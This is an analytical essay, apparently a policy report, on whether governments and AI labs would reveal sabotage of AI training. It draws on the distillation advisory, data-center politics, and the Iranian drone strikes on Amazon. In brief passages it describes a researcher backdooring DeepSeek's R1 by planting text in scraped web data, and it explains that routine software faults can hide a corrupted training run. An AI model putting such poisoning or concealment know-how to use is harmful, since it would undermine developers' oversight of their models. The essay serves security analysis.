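People copy from whoever is ahead, so an American official can complain about distillation and boast at the same time. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as Chan reported. The think tank CNAS (2026) worries that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower", a phrase that also places China behind. Sabotage would be much harder to boast about, because a president who announced it would be telling the country that a rival had got into an American lab and shrunk the American lead.

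The advisory also offered some reassurance to investors, who had panicked in January 2025 because DeepSeek seemed to have trained a leading model for a few million dollars. The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data it had copied. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the document. If DeepSeek's R1 model was cheap because the company had copied expensive American research, then American companies had not been foolish to pay for that research.

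But this can't reassure investors completely. AI labs spend billions on training and hope to earn it back from subscriptions and access fees, which is hard if a competitor can copy a model's abilities and give them away. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, a short time in which to earn enough to justify a data center. American prestige isn't secure either. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in which Chinese models had drawn more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. OpenRouter's users aren't typical of everyone who uses AI, but figures like this worry officials.

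A victim of distillation loses little prestige. Distillation also creates less pressure to retaliate than an attack would, since the people angriest about it mostly want sanctions. Under the decision rule used earlier, the September advisory is therefore very weak evidence of whether Washington would announce a ruined training run.

### How a foreign enemy enters the argument for speed

The agencies argued that copying was a military threat because better Chinese models improve China's "military and cyberattack capabilities", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. An analyst in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", lead Americans to see technological competition as a matter of national security.

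Mahmood had gone further in April. In his paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, he supports the accusation of theft with a criminal conviction. His section on sabotage is mostly about what China "may soon" do, and he reports no damage to any American lab. His one example of tampering with a leading company's model is from 2025, when a Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researcher did it just by changing text on the open internet that he guessed AI companies would collect as training data. Mahmood reasonably asks what a team of Chinese operatives with inside access could do. Still, he wrote about sabotage as part of an existing campaign and then asked Congress to help America "win the AI race".

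#### The data center opponents

In May and June 2026, several Republicans and technology investors began suggesting that China was behind local opposition to American data centers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). On June 4, House Republicans led by Brett Guthrie claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence and asked the administration to investigate (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the request.

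Senator Cotton's office (2026) released another letter, to the Justice Department, on June 10, and a group of House members sent one in July. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that two House committee chairmen urged the tax authorities in September to look into nonprofits that oppose data centers.

There was some Chinese activity. OpenAI reported in June that it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. But the posts got "no authentic engagement", a finding that the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted in its statement condemning them. The July letter, published by Representative Gooden's office (2026), cited Chinese and Russian state media that criticize American data centers while their own governments invest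 heavily in AI. That is hypocritical, but it doesn't show that the criticism persuaded any Americans.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main claims in August. Besides the bots and the state media, he found that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party was funding small activist groups in the United States, and that these groups had helped block data centers in one or two places. He thought this was far too little to explain the backlash. In Heatmap polls he cites, registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center built near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor.

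Many of the opponents are the kind of people Republicans represent. Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition, according to Collins (2026), *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*. In Guthrie's own Kentucky district, at least two counties have passed one-year moratoriums, and a third voted down a data center after 3,000 people signed a petition, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. Several of the letter-writers admit that some concerns are real. Cotton, for instance, mentioned energy costs and the strain on natural resources.

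The accusation is useful to politicians because it lets them describe a county that opposes a data center over higher electricity bills as an obstacle in a contest with China. They made this argument even though no American lab had lost any training time. If someone did sabotage a lab, people who had wanted to slow down would probably hear the argument much more often.

### Could being attacked help American AI developers?

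A government might even want to be seen as a victim. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The government publicly blames a rival for the attack.
2. The public takes the attack as proof of how much is at stake in AI.
3. Officials loosen limits on AI developers, and money flows to them.
4. These gains are worth more than the cost of looking weak.

An American government could blame China for an attack, as its agencies regularly do. But the November breaches showed that it might not be ready to do so while the news was fresh. Announcing an attack without naming a culprit is a poor way to rally a country against a rival, although the survey of West Point cadets suggested that people will often decide for themselves who did it.

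#### What would voters conclude?

Chen and Li quote Bessent as saying in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". A voter who agreed would see sabotage as a reason to develop AI faster.

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. People who think it is developing too fast could easily decide that if AI is dangerous enough for China to attack, it is too dangerous to rush. They might also wonder why the government had let private companies build something so important with such poor security.

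Some people would rally anyway, since those who dislike AI companies may dislike foreign saboteurs more. A peacetime poll about the speed of AI can't show how its respondents would feel after an attack. Brief anger might be enough to pass a spending bill, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who objects to a data center because of the noise.

#### Looser limits, or new ones?

The responses to China's copying suggest that an attack would bring more rules. Mahmood, who wants America to win the race, asks for minimum security standards for all AI developers, including those without military contracts. In response to unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a letter from Representative Bob Latta's office stresses the growing importance of model security. Latta had also signed Guthrie's request to investigate data center opponents. He evidently sees no contradiction between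 building faster and guarding models better. The two are compatible in principle, but in practice guards, background checks and isolated networks slow researchers down.

Background checks could be especially disruptive. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China, and treats them as a security risk. After a confirmed case of Chinese sabotage, Congress might want to keep many of them away from frontier models, and doing so could delay American AI more than the sabotage had.

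A pause is also possible, particularly if the attacker had tampered with a model instead of just delaying it. Engineers would need to check whether other models had the same flaw, and officials might order companies to stop using those models until the checks were finished. Members of Congress who already wanted a pause would have a strong example to cite.

Washington has so far found it easier to restrict Chinese developers than to free American ones from restrictions. In mid-November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries (BIS 2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) praises the rule for helping to "protect America's lead in the AI race". The bureau's announcement didn't mention distillation, so we can't assume the rule resulted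 from the September accusation, but it shows the kind of measure Washington has ready when China is the enemy.

The best case for loosening limits is probably in construction. A president could cite an attack to override local moratoriums or speed up permits for replacement data centers. This would be most convincing if the attack had destroyed buildings, and would make little sense if it had only corrupted a training run.

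#### Would the money come?

Private investors pay for most American AI, so the mobilization benefit depends partly on people who don't invest for patriotic reasons. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., after investors began to doubt AI's financing and returns. News that a foreign agency could ruin a training run would give them another risk to price. Insurers would charge more, and labs would have to spend more on security.

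An attack on an AI lab would hurt the lab but benefit some other companies. If the attacker destroyed chips, Nvidia would sell the lab replacements. If the attacker corrupted a training run, the lab would have to repeat it and pay its cloud provider for more computing time. Security companies would gain business in either case. So some of the loudest calls for a national response might come from companies that had lost nothing, while the lab itself would prefer to keep the attack secret.

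Government money could make up for what nervous investors withhold, but Congress would probably attach conditions. Some of the money would also go to intelligence agencies and the military, so an AI company might not feel it had gained much.

#### The cost of looking weak

The decision rule gives a rough threshold for the benefit. If the secret would otherwise be perfectly safe and the other made-up values stay the same, disclosure is the better choice only if the mobilization benefit exceeds 8, compared with the 2 assumed in the earlier example. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, the benefit needs to exceed only 3, or 6 if the government would get the same sympathy after a leak.

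Even 2 may be too high. Only the support that a government couldn't get without admitting sabotage counts. American officials can already complain about stolen secrets, copied models and supposed Chinese funding of local protests. They could also point to the shock of R1, which damaged nothing in America. Announcing that sabotage had ruined a training run would add to these complaints, but with much greater drawbacks than the others.

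So a White House seems unlikely to reveal a well-kept secret just to rally support for AI. Once the story had leaked, though, the prestige would already be lost, and the president would have good reason to seek whatever political benefit he could from the attack. The victimhood argument therefore helps more in predicting what American officials would say after a leak than whether they would volunteer the news.

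### Foreign hostility and Chinese self-reliance

Chinese officials argue that the United States is trying to hold China back, so China has to make its own chips, models and software. Mao's reply to the advisory and the commerce ministry's complaint about a monopoly over computing power both fit this argument.

Beijing needs a claim of sabotage even less than Washington does to show that its rival is hostile. American chip controls are public and openly meant to limit Chinese AI, and American politicians boast about them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by calling China "our foremost enemy". The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. A Chinese official who wants proof of American hostility can cite the controls without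 admitting that anyone got past Chinese security.

A Chinese lab could also use the chip controls to hide sabotage. If saboteurs delayed its model by four months, the lab could blame the shortage of computing power, and outsiders would believe it because the shortage is real. Unlike claiming an accident, this would still put the blame on the United States. American labs have no excuse quite as convenient, although a company whose data center was late might be tempted to blame foreign-funded protesters.

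The benefits of admitting sabotage would be different in China too. American restrictions limit Chinese developers most, and Washington wouldn't sell China more chips out of sympathy. Beijing also doesn't need public outrage to spend money on AI. Mahmood notes that it already subsidizes up to half the power costs of some large AI data centers. Chinese leaders can censor public demands for a pause, so they would probably worry about them less than American leaders would.

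Whether China would disclose sabotage could depend a great deal on where the flaw came from. If an attacker had tampered with American chips that a Chinese lab had bought legally, announcing it would be a powerful argument for buying from Huawei instead. If the attacker had exploited Chinese equipment, the announcement would embarrass the companies that self-reliance is supposed to promote. A lab could hardly complain publicly about tampering if its chips had been smuggled. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security.

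Sabotage could also strengthen the case for bringing Chinese AI under closer state control. China's computing power is spread among dozens of companies and universities, and Mahmood cites an estimate that it totals about a fifth of what Google owns. An official who wanted to pool it in a single national project could argue that private labs had failed to protect it. The labs' founders might foresee this, which would give them a reason to hide any sabotage they discovered from Beijing as well as from the public, even though the law requires companies to report serious incidents within hours.

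## The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at several of its neighbors. A lab could hide a corrupted training run from ministers and the public, but Amazon could not hide these strikes. Even so, the company took about a day and a half to say what had hit its buildings.

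### From "power issue" to "drone strikes"

Something struck the first site at about 4:30 pm in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amazon posted its explanations on the public status page where customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), check for faults.

| Time in the UAE | Time since impact | Amazon's wording | What it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 5:19 pm | 49 minutes | A "localized power issue" | A setback |
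| March 1, 9:41 pm | 5 hours | "Objects" had struck the site, "creating sparks and fire" | A setback with a physical cause |
| March 3, 4:19 am | 36 hours | Drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE, and a strike nearby had damaged one in Bahrain | An attack, and the kind of damage it did |

The first two times come from Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* and the third from w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). It was still the afternoon of March 2 at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle when the last post went up.

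Amazon's first post resembles the "infrastructure problems" of the hypothetical lab at the start. It was true, and 49 minutes after the impact Amazon may not have known much more. Its later use of "objects" is harder to excuse as ignorance, because by then firefighters had shut off the power and Iranian weapons were hitting targets around Dubai. TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied a connection with the war. Reporters made the connection themselves. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* correctly named Iran but mistook the drones for missiles.

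Amazon may have wanted to inspect the buildings first, or to agree on its wording with the local authorities it was working with, but nobody has shown which.

In the final version, Amazon still didn't name Iran. It blamed drone strikes "due to the ongoing conflict in the Middle East" and didn't say whether anyone had aimed at Amazon in particular. Amazon's public account had grown more detailed for about two days, but by the morning of March 4 Amazon had told customers that it would send them further updates directly, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), a status page where that software company had been relaying Amazon's news.

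### What Iran said and the Pentagon didn't

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to "identify the role" of such centers in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

The claim is odd because Bahrain is the one place where Amazon reported a near miss. Perhaps the drone was aimed at the data center and missed, or perhaps it landed nearby by chance and Iran took credit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that Iran very probably did aim at the data centers in the UAE, because it had been hitting other targets fairly precisely and a data center is a large one. Another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, later published a list of what the Revolutionary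 Guard considered legitimate targets, including the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The Emirati defense forces announced that Iran had fired two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones at the country, 404 Media reported. That made it easy to guess what the "objects" were. But neither 404 Media nor RUSI quotes an Emirati or Bahraini official about the data centers. Both governments had a reason to say little, since Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies and depend on a reputation as peaceful places to invest. Bahrain had also put most of its government's data in Amazon's Bahrain region, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*.

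The American military said the least. It uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, among other things, but it didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. When DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether the three sites had been doing any work for the US government, a spokesperson pointed to the status page. The Pentagon didn't immediately reply. The military may have had little to disclose, since Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, although some contractors' data could have been in the Gulf.

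If the Pentagon had anything to disclose, it had the same reason to stay silent as the censors of 1945. Iran said it wanted to find out whether these sites served the American military, and RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew beforehand. An official who confirmed or denied that a military system had gone offline would have answered that question, and after a denial Iran could have looked for a better target.

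Amazon described the damage to its buildings, while the government said nothing about what had been running inside them. If an AI data center were damaged, an American lab could likewise report the damage while Washington stayed silent about the work done there. Outsiders would struggle to identify that work, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs, and they can move it between sites.

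### Why Amazon couldn't hide the damage

About 60 Amazon services went down in the region. Amazon divides each region into at least three "availability zones", physically separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, too many for the remaining one to cover. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists some of the businesses that reported trouble, including the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and three large Emirati banks. Amazon also needed its customers to move their work out of the Middle East, and it would have struggled to justify that if it had blamed the outage on a power cut.

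Iran's claim probably mattered less than the outages, because it seems to have come, or at least to have become widely known, after Amazon had acknowledged the drones. Neither an Associated Press report of March 3 (Chan 2026, in *Iran's revenge*) nor DefenseScoop's report from that week mentions the claim.

Amazon had little to lose by admitting the attack. The guards, fences and cameras at its data centers are meant to keep out intruders, and nobody expected them to stop a drone. The United States was already at war with Iran, so the news added little to the pressure to retaliate. With exposure almost certain and so little to lose, the decision rule used earlier would favor disclosure under almost any assumptions, so it is surprising that Amazon waited 36 hours.

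The case is good evidence of how a company responds to a military strike on a data center, but much weaker evidence of how one would respond to covert sabotage. These were commercial cloud sites in foreign countries during an open war, and nobody has reported that they were training frontier models. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a long recovery, but the company had to repair buildings and restore services, not admit that a model had been ruined.

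### When the attacker does the talking

RUSI suggests that Iran might have attacked the data centers to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to damage or learn about military systems, or to disrupt ordinary life. An attack scares off investors more when they know who did it and that the attacker might strike again, so Iran had good reason to claim responsibility.

A government that sabotaged a rival's lab just to slow it down would instead want to keep the attack secret, because publicity would invite retaliation and help the victim find the intruders. A government that wanted to send a warning, as in MAIM, would need the victim to understand what had happened, but it could explain this privately. The attackers most likely to go public are probably those who want to frighten investors or make people distrust a model. A victim estimating how likely the sabotage is to become public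 should therefore consider what the attacker wanted as well as who in its own organization might leak.

Attackers can also lie, as in Delaney's example of a false claim to have planted malicious code. If a foreign intelligence service anonymously claimed credit for an accidental fire at an American data center, the company would truthfully call it an accident, but for some weeks it would look the same as a company covering up an attack. The Bahrain claim is a mild example, since outsiders still can't tell whether Iran meant to hit that site.

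A claim to have damaged a target is more convincing with satellite images, and more countries can now get them. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that Iran bought a satellite from a Chinese company and used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. A government with its own satellite can check the damage from its attack without waiting for the victim's statement, and can publish what it finds.

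### What outsiders can see of an AI site

#### Satellite images

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center from commercial satellite images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the researchers, from the group Epoch AI, counted and measured the cooling units outside each building and estimated how much heat they could remove. That gave a power capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. The researchers also found signs of activity. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which meant that the blades were turning.

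They concluded that three of the four buildings were running. To estimate computing capacity from power, they used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside, and allowed for racks that were probably empty. They estimated that the capacity equaled that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

This method would reveal a collapsed roof or a building that never opened, but it is much less useful for detecting a temporary setback. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a dated log of the site, was updated on November 6, but its latest image is from August 20. It has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026, so it wouldn't show a building that stood idle throughout that winter. Spy satellites can presumably photograph the site more often, but the governments that own them choose what to publish.

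The estimate is also imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If sabotage destroyed 30,000 of these, the remaining 51,000 would still be well within that range. Unless a whole building stopped operating, the estimate alone would give no reason to suspect anything.

Chinese data centers are harder to track through public records than American ones. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant doesn't file annual reports with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never sold shares to the public. Their company, SemiAnalysis, has now mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, which should narrow the range of estimates. But an investor trying to learn why a Chinese developer wrote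 off a lot of equipment might still have no accounts to read.

#### Electricity

A big data center that suddenly stops drawing power disturbs the grid. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, more than 3 gigawatts of data centers in Virginia once disconnected themselves after a minor fault on a transmission line, and instruments could detect the effect as far away as Illinois. Bisnow, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that state filings in Texas record 30 sudden disconnections since 2020.

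These records are good evidence that a site stopped using the grid, but they are poor evidence of why. The Virginia data centers switched to backup generators to protect their equipment from an ordinary fault, so their computers may have kept running. In a similar event there in July 2024, 60 facilities dropped off the grid together, according to Power Magazine. An observer who treated every sudden drop as a possible attack would have had many false alarms. China's grid belongs to the state, so foreign observers would probably see less of this kind of data there.

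#### What nobody outside can see

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe things that are very hard to observe. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for roughly this reason. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too quick for spies to follow and to be spread across many labs and work sites.

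The same problem makes sabotage easier to hide. A quietly degraded training run would look normal in satellite images and power-use data, and it would cause no outage for customers to notice. The model might be released late, but delays usually have innocent explanations.

He thinks China can watch American labs more easily than the reverse, because security at American companies is lax and a closed state has fewer limits on hunting for spies. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models, which helps foreigners somewhat. If he is right, Beijing is more likely to learn of a secret setback at an American lab than Washington is to learn of one at a Chinese lab. The public might still not find out. If Beijing caused the setback, it would probably have known already, and if someone else did, Beijing might stay quiet to protect its source inside the lab.

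Arnold also points out that a government that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced than it is. This could make even an honest admission hard to believe. If a Chinese lab announced that saboteurs had ruined its best model, some American analysts would suspect that the model was fine and that Beijing wanted Washington to relax.

The most detailed information about training still comes from people. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about his company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models, none of which satellite images could have shown.

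### Fires and power failures as cover

A claim that damage was accidental is easier to believe when accidents are common. In October 2026, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reported new figures from the Energy Incident Register, an independent, publicly accessible database. The register listed 8 incidents at data centers in 2024, 20 in 2025 and, by then, 19 in 2026.

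The register draws on published reports, so it leaves out any incident a company kept quiet. Its first version covered 26 countries and listed 93 incidents since 2010, 52 of them fires or overheating, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). The total then grew to 174, but only 50 of those were from 2024 or later, so nearly all the additions were older cases. Incidents since 2024 were about five times as frequent as the 2010 to 2023 average on the first count, but only about twice as frequent on the revised count.

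There are also many more data centers than before. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, found that outages per site had fallen for five years in a row, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*. Individual sites have probably become more reliable, even though the public hears about more fires.

In 53 of the original 93 cases, the published accounts didn't say which piece of equipment was responsible, so a vague explanation from a company with something to hide wouldn't stand out. The register might not catch a false explanation either. It publishes some entries from first reports, marks them as provisional and rechecks them as more sources appear, as it did with *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026). It also lists suspected arson, for example in *Suspected deliberate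 fire at Areti electrical cabin in Rome* (2026). But if nobody publishes a suspicion of sabotage, the register will list the fire as an ordinary one.

First explanations are often wrong even when nobody is lying. Early reports blamed batteries for a fire at a data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, in May 2025. Investigators later traced the fire to an electrical cabinet in the backup power system, according to Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026). Causes also overlap. Texas A&M Engineering's *Chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026) describes how a battery installation mistake can cause an electrical fault, which can then start a fire. An investigator who finds bad workmanship would normally have no reason to ask whether it was deliberate.

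Equipment failures at AI data centers are especially easy to explain without sabotage. The centers' demand for power jumps up and down as thousands of chips start and stop together, and these swings wear out the equipment connected to them. One energy executive compared a gigawatt site to a city the size of Boston in which half the load can flicker on and off every few seconds, according to Fortune's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). If a transformer failed at such a site, most engineers would suspect wear long before they suspected Chinese sabotage.

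But fires are rare at any one data center. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 data centers, including those in China. If 20 incidents a year were spread evenly among 6,000 sites, each site would have one about every 300 years. The real rate must be higher, because the register misses many incidents and AI sites strain their equipment more. Even so, a fire in the building where a leading lab was about to finish its best model would be quite a coincidence, and a second would be very hard to attribute to chance. Fires also bring in firefighters, insurers and investigators who don't work for the lab. In the UAE, for example, Amazon had to wait for permission to turn its power back on.

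Software faults are a much better cover story. Large training clusters have them every few hours, and nobody outside the company investigates. Even the engineers can mistake tampering for a bug, as happened at ByteDance. A lab that lost six weeks to a corrupted run could blame the same kinds of faults it had been fixing all year, and most of the faults it listed would be real.
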